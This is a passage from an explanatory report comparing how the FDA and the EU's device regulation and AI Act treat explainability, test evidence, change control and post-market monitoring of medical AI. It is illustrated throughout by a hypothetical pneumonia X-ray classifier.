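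The draft uses "validation" more narrowly than most machine-learning researchers do. It counts checks made while adjusting a model, and what researchers call internal testing, as development. It reserves "validation" for objective evidence that a device can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. If the developers of the pneumonia classifier had used their held-out X-rays to choose between versions, good results on those X-rays would count as development and would not validate the device.

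Several of the draft's recommendations would help a hospital judge whether the test results apply to it:

- The application should list compatible input devices and ways of acquiring images. If Hospital C's newer scanner isn't on the list, the hospital knows that the company hasn't vouched for its images.
- Developers should use representative data for development, testing and monitoring, and evaluate performance across subgroups. The FDA's definition of bias covers systematic errors in particular healthcare settings or with particular input devices, as well as errors that depend on sex or age. By this definition, a classifier that detects 90% of pneumonias overall but only half of those at Hospital B is biased.
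- If users can choose between preset alert thresholds, the company should describe how the device performs at each. Epic's sepsis model, for which the same cutoff caught very different shares of cases at different hospitals, shows why this matters.

A list of compatible scanners may be hard to write. Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at Mass General Brigham, said of the hospital system's 2,000 scanners that "none of them are the same". Dreyer thinks it isn't realistic to expect one device to work on every scanner, MedTech Dive reported.

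The FDA acknowledges in the draft that many models are opaque and may rely on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism. The metal letter fits that description. But the FDA's remedies are clearer information for users, representative data and subgroup tests. It doesn't ask developers to find out and report which correlations the model uses. Where the draft covers a device's features, it mentions heat maps only as an example of a display that users might turn on or off. The FDA says a company that offers such a display should describe how it could affect users' decisions. This treats the heat map as part of the product, with possible risks of its own, which seems right to me because heat maps often highlight things that a model ignores.

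The draft is weaker on what happens after a device is sold. The FDA warns that the data a device receives can drift from the data used in development without users noticing, and the draft includes a section on monitoring. But one group that commented on the draft objected that the FDA "encourages, but does not require" monitoring and does not clearly set out mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits.

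### The joint principles with Canada and the UK

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. The agencies define transparency as how clearly a company communicates appropriate information about a device to the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic (how it reached a result). Explainability is a narrower term for how well a person can understand that logic.

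Because of the words "when available," a company whose network nobody can explain can still follow the principles by disclosing everything else, including known biases and gaps in the data. For a forecast about Hospital C, those disclosures may be more useful than an explanation. A radiologist who reads that the test included no images from a certain scanner learns about a limit of the evidence that a heat map can't show.

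The principles are not binding. Separately, the MHRA's 2022 program for reforming the rules on medical software included a project called Glass Box, about how people's ability to interpret an AI device affects its safety and effectiveness. That also makes interpretation a question about users, which a test with users could answer.

### Authorizing versions that don't exist yet

Developers may want to retrain a classifier after release, for example to handle a new scanner. Normally, a significant change could require a new application. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry them out and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can later make those changes without applying again.

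The FDA authorized the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit authority, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published joint principles for these plans in 2023, and the FDA issued its final guidance on them in December 2024. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) notes that the guidance covers AI in general, although most of the plans the FDA had reviewed involved machine learning.

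For the pneumonia classifier, a plan might say that the company will add images from a new scanner to the training data, retrain the network, and test it on 300 new pneumonia patients whose X-rays came from that scanner. The company could release the new version only if the 95% interval for sensitivity is entirely above 85%. A version that detected 270 of the 300 cases would pass because its interval would start at about 86%, but 264 would be too few because the interval would start at about 84%.

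When the FDA authorizes such a plan, the company has not yet trained the future version, so nobody can inspect explanations of it. Explanations of the current version are a poor substitute, since even networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unfamiliar data. A preset test can be applied to any version, but it can miss problems that nobody thought to test for. It also becomes less reliable if the company keeps retraining and testing on the same patients until a version passes.

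Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* also describes expectations for how the plan should handle monitoring after release, including what should trigger a response and how to roll back a bad update. The FDA may require labels to tell users that the device has such a plan. After an update, the label should summarize the change and the evidence for it. A doctor who had learned to work around the old version's mistakes would need to know that the new version may make different ones.

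### What companies disclose about their tests

Hospitals can't judge a device by its test results if the company doesn't publish them. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) read the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective tests, which use existing data. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 692 devices in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. The table compares their findings with the FDA's 2025 recommendations.

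| Recommended in the 2025 draft | What public documents disclosed |
|---|---|
| Data that represent the places of use | 93 of 130 devices: no reported test at more than one site |
| Performance across subgroups | 17 of 130 devices: subgroup performance considered |
| Representative patients | 3.6% of 692 devices: race or ethnicity reported; 18.4%: age reported |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.0% of 692 devices: a prospective study after release |

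In the earlier review, 59 summaries gave no sample size, and the median among the rest was 300. If 90 of 300 patients had pneumonia and a classifier detected 81 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 82% to 95%, even if future patients were just like those in the test.

These devices came before the draft, so their makers could not have followed it. The FDA also sees confidential files that the public doesn't, so a test may have been run even if its result is missing from the public summary. But a hospital has only the public documents. If a summary doesn't list the test sites, the hospital can't tell whether any of them resembled its own. The draft includes an example of a public summary with a model card, a short standard description of a model, which could fill this gap if companies used it.

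### Software that a doctor can check

In 2016, Congress decided that some decision support software is not a medical device. The company then needs no FDA authorization to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29, 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions in the law:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
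2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, rather than a patient, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

The pneumonia classifier fails the first condition because it analyzes X-rays, and no explanation can change that, however faithful. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, provided the diagnosis follows clinical guidelines and a professional reviews it. If the program also analyzed the image to produce the findings, it would be a device subject to FDA oversight.

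The FDA recommends that companies provide information that lets a doctor review the basis for the software's recommendations. The software or its label should describe the intended patients and the required inputs. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. With each recommendation, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and flag problems such as missing or corrupted inputs.

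Feature attributions are not on this list. The closest item is a summary of the general approach, which could be as broad as "machine learning" or could include the software's logic. So even when transparency takes the place of FDA review, much of the information disclosed is about testing. But a doctor has to evaluate the test results, and no FDA reviewer has checked them before sale.

A doctor needs time to do this, so the FDA's exemption doesn't cover software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. For example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure can be exempt from oversight, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours can't. The agency still hasn't said exactly when a decision counts as time-critical (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*,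 2026). A sepsis warning like Epic's seems to be subject to oversight. The pneumonia risk score that Caruana and colleagues studied is harder to classify, because doctors could read its rules but its purpose was to help decide whether to admit someone who was already ill.

The asthma rule in that project is a good argument for the exception, since doctors who read it saw that acting on it would be dangerous. But the exception assumes that doctors who can review the basis for the software's advice will usually improve on it, and they may not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that doctors catch 60 of these but also reject 90 of the 900 right ones. If each rejection of a right recommendation leads to a wrong decision, the doctors make 130 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they had followed the software. If they rejected only 30 of the right ones, the total would fall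 to 70. These figures are invented, and finding the real ones requires testing doctors and software together.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI devices, which produce text or other content, are harder to test because users can ask them almost anything. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change policy. The FDA also left open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas.

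The FDA had little experience with generative AI devices to draw on. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorized any. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, names one from December 2025, made by UpDoc, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The two sources may disagree partly over definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol.

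The FDA suggests rating risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting on its own. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Advice on adjusting insulin would rank high on this scale and advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, though both only give information. Software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat would rank below software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

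Transparency affects where a device falls on these scales. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the FDA notes that a simple measurement can carry significant risk if users can't independently check whether it is correct. For the same reason, software for patients may rank higher than software for doctors. A company can't lower the rating just by adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor", because the software still gives the patient an instruction.

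Testing before sale would have two stages. The first is benchmarking, in which the company runs the device on standard, reusable sets of test cases. The FDA lists ten areas to test, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, whether it stays within its intended scope, whether its answers hold up when someone rewords the question, and how well it serves people with different accents or levels of literacy. Testers would evaluate the finished product rather than the general-purpose model inside it.

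None of the ten areas is about whether the device's stated reasons match its computation. The closest ones cover false confidence, which would count as a safety failure, and users' tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily. Opacity is still part of the motivation. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's summary of two studies that call generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The studies respond by proposing more frequent checks of performance, similar to the exams, supervised practice and periodic reevaluation that doctors go through.

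Benchmarks have their own weaknesses. A model may have seen a public test during training, or the test cases may not represent actual patients. The second stage, clinical confirmation, is meant to check how the device performs in realistic use. The FDA describes five approaches, from the least to the most demanding:

- Run the device on past patients' data.
- Run it in a clinic but hide its outputs from the people providing care (shadow deployment).
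- Have trained actors play patients.
- Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
- Conduct a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial.

Shadow deployment would suit the pneumonia classifier well. Hospital C could run it on every new X-ray for some months and have radiologists label a sample, without its errors affecting anyone's treatment. The results would cover the hospital's own scanner and patients, so nobody would have to predict from heat maps how the classifier would perform on them.

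Many questions remain about how to score generative devices. When there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. It also asks whether testers should sometimes compare it with what patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. In some cases, the FDA notes, testers should evaluate the doctor and the device as a team, which the decision support exception doesn't require.

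### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

In the most contentious part of the paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors the device more closely after release. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each change, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, or watch for drift in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

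Innolitics strongly favors this trade, which would save its clients money before they have any sales, but its argument is still serious. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody could have predicted from that study. The evidence from Hospital C supports this point.

But monitoring finds a failure only after it has started to affect patients. In the earlier example, where sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, a hospital needed about 100 labeled pneumonia patients to notice. By then, the device would have missed about 20 of them instead of 10. If 50 hospitals started using it at once without sharing data, it would miss about 500 additional cases before they all noticed. Pooling their results would reveal an average drop much sooner but could hide a failure at a single hospital. I think the trade makes most sense when errors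 are easy to reverse, or when shadow deployment has already ruled out the worst failures.

The FDA may not end up using data from after release to settle questions about effectiveness. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, earlier guidance already allowed this for some remaining questions, but the agency has been reluctant to do it in practice. Some of the proposed monitoring might also require new legal powers.

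Changes to the underlying model make monitoring more important. Many generative devices rely on another company's model, which that company could update without the device maker doing anything. Test results and explanations from the old model might then no longer apply. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, such as where their training data came from, how the model tends to fail in healthcare, and whether they will announce updates. Device makers could refer to that file but would still have to prove that their own product works. This transparency toward the regulator would mainly help reviewers and device makers decide what to test and when to test again.

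### What commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objects to general "competency". It wants companies to show how a device performs on specific tasks and where it is and isn't reliable, which are claims a test can support. The Chamber also asks for examples of when shadow deployment would produce good enough evidence.

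Commenters have also disagreed about who should monitor devices after release. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, patients called for stronger reporting while industry groups opposed universal monitoring requirements, MedTech Dive reported. Device makers argued that the FDA's existing quality rules were enough, as RAPS reported in *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association suggested letting companies submit detailed monitoring plans in return for a simpler clearance process, a trade similar to the one in the 2026 paper.

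Medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for the reporting. In October 2026, provider groups similarly argued that developers should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers have the model and the test data, but new failures would first appear in the hospitals' patients, so developers would also need the hospitals' labeled cases to evaluate a device.

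## How the EU AI Act and device rules treat transparency and performance

A company that wants to sell the pneumonia classifier in the European Union applies to a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority has designated to check products before sale. There is no central agency like the FDA to apply to. Two laws matter for this check. The Medical Devices Regulation (2017) already applies and is mostly about how well a device performs. The AI Act (2024) adds duties on testing, transparency and human oversight, but for medical devices most of these apply only from August 2028. Neither law lets a company offer explanations of past outputs in place of evidence about performance.

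### What device law requires of software

The Medical Devices Regulation doesn't mention artificial intelligence or explainability. Its Annex I requires a device to achieve the performance its maker intends under normal conditions of use. Makers must design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. If a device is used with other equipment, such as an X-ray scanner, the combination must be safe and the maker must list any restrictions. Model G would be repeatable but would fail the performance requirement if its intended use included the new scanner.

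The evidence comes from a clinical evaluation, in which the maker collects and assesses clinical data to verify that the device is safe and performs as intended. Article 61 of the regulation requires "sufficient clinical evidence" but leaves the maker to specify and justify how much is sufficient. For software, 2020 guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, divides the evaluation into three parts:

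1. Valid clinical association: the output has an established link with the patient's condition.
2. Technical performance: the software accurately and reliably produces the intended output from its inputs.
3. Clinical performance: the output is clinically relevant for the intended patients and use.

The first part is about the model's output, not its reasons. A company can use the medical literature to show that signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are useful for diagnosis, even if it doesn't know whether its network uses the lungs or the metal letter.

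A company may also rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but the EU's criteria for equivalence require the two devices to have similar software algorithms. If a company replaces hand-written rules with a neural network, reusing the earlier device's clinical data is therefore harder in the EU than under the FDA's 510(k) route.

Software that provides information for diagnosis is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes, so the classifier's maker must use a notified body. The body audits the company's quality management and reviews technical documentation, including test results. But for class IIa, it only has to review the documentation of a representative device in each category. A company with several similar products might therefore start selling one before any outsider has examined its test results.

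After release, the company must keep collecting data on the device's safety and performance. For a class IIa device, it must update a safety report at least every two years.

### The duties that the AI Act adds

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 6 of the amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), divides these systems into two groups. The first includes AI systems that are themselves regulated products, if product law requires an outside body to check them. The classifier belongs to this group. The second consists of systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

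Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for the system, Article 43 covers the check before sale, and Articles 72 and 86 apply once the system is in use. Some of these duties produce evidence about the system's future behavior, and others produce information for users.

| Article | Main duty | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Test against preset metrics before sale | Evidence about future behavior |
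| 13 | Make outputs usable and supply instructions | Information for users, including expected accuracy |
| 14 | Let people notice and override errors | Information and controls for users |
| 15 | Keep accuracy and robustness appropriate and consistent | A requirement on future behavior itself |
| 43 | Show before sale that the system meets the requirements | A check of both evidence and information |
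| 72 | Collect data on performance in use | Evidence about behavior after sale |
| 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people affected | Information about a past decision |

### Tests against preset thresholds

Article 9 requires the maker to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its intended purpose. Setting the threshold first prevents the maker from deciding what counts as good after seeing the results. But the Act doesn't specify the metrics or thresholds, so the maker chooses both.

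Whether the test supports a forecast for Hospital C depends on which patients it includes. The Act defines testing data as data used in an independent evaluation to confirm a system's expected performance before sale (Osborne Clarke's copy). The Act doesn't specify whether those data may come from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Suppose the developers test the classifier on the held-out fifth of the pool from Hospitals A and B, and it detects 576 of the 640 pneumonia images. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 87% to 92%, so the classifier would pass a preset threshold of 85%, but the result wouldn't show how it performs on images from the new scanner at Hospital C.

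Article 10 gives the best argument against accepting such a test. It requires data to be sufficiently representative and to account for the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting of intended use. If the company wants to sell the classifier to any European hospital, two hospitals that differ in their patients and their use of a metal letter look like a poor sample. But the duty extends only as far as required by the intended purpose, which the company defines.

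Article 9 also requires the maker to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" and reduce them through design where technically feasible. Zech and colleagues described hospital-specific shortcuts in pneumonia models in 2018, so a company would now struggle to argue that such shortcuts are unforeseeable. Heat maps can help at this stage because they may suggest specific risks to test for.

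Testing may include trials in real-world conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended the rules for such trials to AI in medical devices and most other regulated products. A company could run a trial of the classifier at Hospital C before sale but isn't required to. If it does, it must also follow device law on clinical studies.

### What the maker must tell hospitals

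Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers (the Act's term for users, here hospitals rather than patients) to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Among the items it lists for the instructions, the closest to post hoc explanation is a description of the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". The maker has to include this description only "where applicable", so the article doesn't seem to require post hoc explanations.

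The words "where applicable" would have little purpose if every high-risk system had to explain its outputs. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, could support that stricter reading, because it describes the aim as enabling deployers to understand how the system works, which is difficult with a network of several million parameters. However, recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties of their own.

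A hospital can interpret an output without a heat map if it knows how often that output is correct. At Hospital C, where 5% of patients have pneumonia, about 32% of the classifier's alarms would be correct at the earlier rates of 90% detection and 10% false alarms. A doctor can use this figure, which a heat map can't provide, to decide what to do after an alarm.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the level of accuracy that the maker has tested "and which can be expected", along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The expected accuracy is close to a forecast. If the combined network of Zech and colleagues were a product, instructions that correctly reported only its score at the training hospitals would mislead a hospital in Indiana about how well it would perform there.

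Other items on the list help in judging whether a forecast applies. When appropriate, the maker has to specify suitable input data, describe the test data and report performance for particular groups of patients. The words "when appropriate" could allow a company to disclose little, but a hospital would still have grounds to ask which scanners were used in the test.

### Human oversight

Article 14, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. This article fits heat maps more naturally than any other part of the Act, because the duty to enable correct interpretation mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available". The Act gives these tools only as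 an example and doesn't require a company to create any.

The same article warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A persuasive heat map could make this bias worse. If the map highlights the lungs while the network responds to the metal letter, a radiologist may accept a false alarm they would otherwise have questioned.

A company that relies on heat maps for human oversight of an X-ray classifier ought to test whether the maps help radiologists catch the classifier's errors. It could ask radiologists to read the same X-rays with and without the maps and count the errors they catch each way. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a study. But the testing required by Article 9 has to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in this part of the Act, including human oversight, so a notified body would have a reasonable basis for requesting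 one.

### Accuracy over the system's life

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to regulating predictions about how a deployed model will behave. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A system that does well on validation data but performs badly a year later doesn't meet this requirement. The maker must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions.

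It's unclear how much change the article covers. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, but it doesn't mention distribution shift by name or limit how far accuracy may fall. A scanner that stores images with the gray scale reversed could count as an inconsistency in the environment. A rise in the number of patients with old tuberculosis scars fits the wording less well, although it could reduce accuracy as much.

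Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until these exist, two companies could test the same classifier in very different ways and both declare its robustness appropriate.

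The duty could still have serious consequences. Under Article 20, a maker who has reason to think that a system no longer meets the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If sensitivity at Hospital C fell from 90% to 80%, the maker could argue that 80% was still appropriate, but would find it harder to argue that performance had been consistent.

### Who checks the evidence

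For the classifier, the amended Article 43 adds the AI Act's requirements to the existing device-law assessment. The company follows the usual device procedure, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements. Bodies that already assess devices may do this if they have shown suitable expertise and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

Under Annex VII of the Act, notified bodies can access the training, validation and testing data where relevant. They can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the company's tests don't satisfy them, they must carry out adequate tests themselves. If all other reasonable means prove insufficient, they can also request access to the trained model, including its parameters. So a notified body could paste the metal letter onto test images instead of relying on heat maps the company chose. If the body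 rejects a system because of its training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

The order of these powers suggests that legislators saw examining a model's internals as a last resort, after documents, data and tests. This fits the evidence on prediction reasonably well, although access to the parameters might matter for a model like G.

Outside medicine, many makers can assess their own systems. Under Article 43, this applies to the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III:

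- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring and some insurance
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and democratic processes

The maker of a biometric system, such as some kinds of face recognition, can choose to assess the system itself only if it has applied harmonized standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other uses.

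A company that assesses its own system must still test and document it, and authorities can inspect it later. But if the maker of a hiring tool concludes from sensible-looking SHAP scores that the tool will work as intended, no outsider has to review that judgment before the tool is sold.

Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the maker planned in the first assessment. This exclusion resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

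### Monitoring after sale

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires makers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). This goes further than the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which encourages monitoring but mostly doesn't require it. A medical device maker can add the monitoring required by Article 72 to the plan it already has under device law, provided the level of protection is equivalent (*Article 72*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal).

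The hardest part is getting labels. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the article doesn't specify how many cases anyone has to label or how soon a company must detect a drop in performance. A company could avoid paying for labels by collecting complaints and tracking the classifier's outputs, but it might then miss a change in what lung opacities indicate.

The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans, but Regulation 2026/1744 replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. Companies will have more freedom to fit monitoring to their products, but hospitals may find the resulting data harder to compare.

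### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The organization that used the AI system must explain the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. A company that rejects a job applicant might have to disclose that software ranked the applications and that the applicant's lack of a required certificate was decisive. The article doesn't mention feature attributions or any other technical account of the model.

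This right covers only high-risk uses listed in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover the pneumonia classifier, which is high-risk because it is a regulated medical device. But some medical devices may also have a listed use, such as triaging emergency patients or helping public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Article 86 could apply to decisions based on those devices.

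The earlier patient who is refused dialysis might therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 if a public authority used the model to decide eligibility, but a patient whose pneumonia the classifier missed would not. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, the new right may add little in practice to the similar right in EU data protection law. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

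The Act protects people differently in its two groups of high-risk systems. Most makers of systems for the listed uses can assess their own products, but people affected by decisions can demand an explanation. An outside body checks medical devices like the classifier, while patients get no new right to an explanation. This division makes some sense if explanations mainly help people contest past decisions and tests mainly help predict future performance.

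### Dates, overlaps and unfinished rules

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. Accounts of the original timetable differ, partly because the Act had one general date and an exception for AI in regulated products. The original dates in the table come from SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, a copy of the 2024 text, and the new ones come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

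| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for medical devices. Recital 40 of the amending regulation can confuse readers because it gives August 2, 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties but omits the exception to that date.

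The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Articles 6 to 27. The right to an explanation starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the rule that makes the listed uses high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether a rejected job applicant can already use the right.

Medical devices remain under both laws. To reduce duplication, Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission may limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but only if the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Risk management and quality management are likely candidates for limits, since device law covers both in detail. Dropping the duty to use test data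 that reflect the setting of use would be harder to justify, because device law has no equally specific rule about data.

A larger change may come from a revision of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. It would move medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. In July 2026, legislators made this move for machinery but not for medical devices, and the December proposal had not become law at that point. The Commission now has to write corresponding requirements into machinery law. If the December proposal passes in its original form, the duties in Articles 9 to 15 would bind the classifier only to the extent that device law adopted similar ones.

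Technical standards are also late. If a maker follows a harmonized standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, so the standards may largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice. In February, VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) described prEN 18285, the standard on conformity assessment, as still forthcoming. Legislators cited delayed standards as a main reason for the postponement and told the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

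In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, a committee of member states under the AI Act, published joint guidance answering common questions about how the two laws apply together. This guidance predates the postponement and the new power to limit duties. The Commission has until August 1, 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the two sets of procedures.

### One file in two systems

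Suppose a company wants to sell the pneumonia classifier to hospitals in the United States and the EU. In its file, the company reports that the classifier detected 576 of 640 pneumonias in held-out images from Hospitals A and B. It also includes 50 saliency maps, all highlighting the lungs, and statements from two radiologists that the maps look medically sensible. The company hasn't tested the classifier anywhere else.

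| Part of the file | FDA | EU device law | EU AI Act, from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at A and B only | Draft guidance recommends data that represent the intended use | Maker must justify why the clinical evidence is sufficient | Test data must be representative and reflect the setting of use |
| Saliency maps | A display whose effect on users the company should describe | No specific rule; general safety and usability rules apply | A possible aid to interpretation, which the instructions should describe |
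| No data from use | Monitoring mostly voluntary | Plan for monitoring required | Plan for monitoring required |

In the United States, the FDA would probably ask for more test data. For example, its rule for software that sorts X-rays by urgency requires enough test cases to estimate performance for important groups, including groups defined by how the image was taken, across the intended patients and equipment. If the company sold the classifier for that purpose, a test without Hospital C's type of scanner would clearly be incomplete unless the company excluded that scanner from the intended use. For other purposes, the reviewer would rely more on comparison with an older device and on nonbinding guidance. The saliency maps would not replace the missing test data, and the exception for decision support software would not apply because the classifier analyzes images.

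An EU notified body applying device law should object for a similar reason. The company has to show sufficient clinical evidence for normal conditions of use, and conditions at two hospitals may not be normal for the rest of Europe. But the company itself proposes and justifies the level of evidence, so the outcome depends heavily on how critically the body reads that justification. If the classifier is in class IIa and the company has similar products, the body might not review this file before sale.

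From August 2028, the AI Act would give the body more specific grounds for objecting. The body could cite the duty to use data that reflect the setting of use, or ask how the company arrived at the accuracy that hospitals "can expect". It could also run its own tests. A test on 300 pneumonia patients from several other hospitals would address the main weakness in the file, while 500 more saliency maps from A and B would not.

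None of these binding rules expressly requires a test at a hospital that contributed no training data. In both systems, the company can also narrow its claim. If it sold the classifier only for use at Hospitals A and B with their current scanners, the held-out test would be much more relevant, but the company would still have to report how well the classifier works at each hospital. The evidence would not cover use at any other hospital.

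The rules also leave open what happens if the maps are misleading. Article 13 requires instructions to be correct and clear. If the maps highlight the lungs while the network uses the metal letter, instructions that present the maps as the reasons for its outputs would arguably break that rule. But the Act doesn't define how faithful an explanation has to be or how to measure this. Following the FDA's recommendation to describe how a display could affect users might show that the maps persuade doctors, but not whether the maps are accurate.

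When a system reaches the market may matter more than any of these differences. Under the amended transition rules, a high-risk system already on the EU market before August 2, 2028 generally has to meet the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. The company could therefore start selling the classifier in 2027 under device law alone and still be selling the same design on those terms in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but the amended rule doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.
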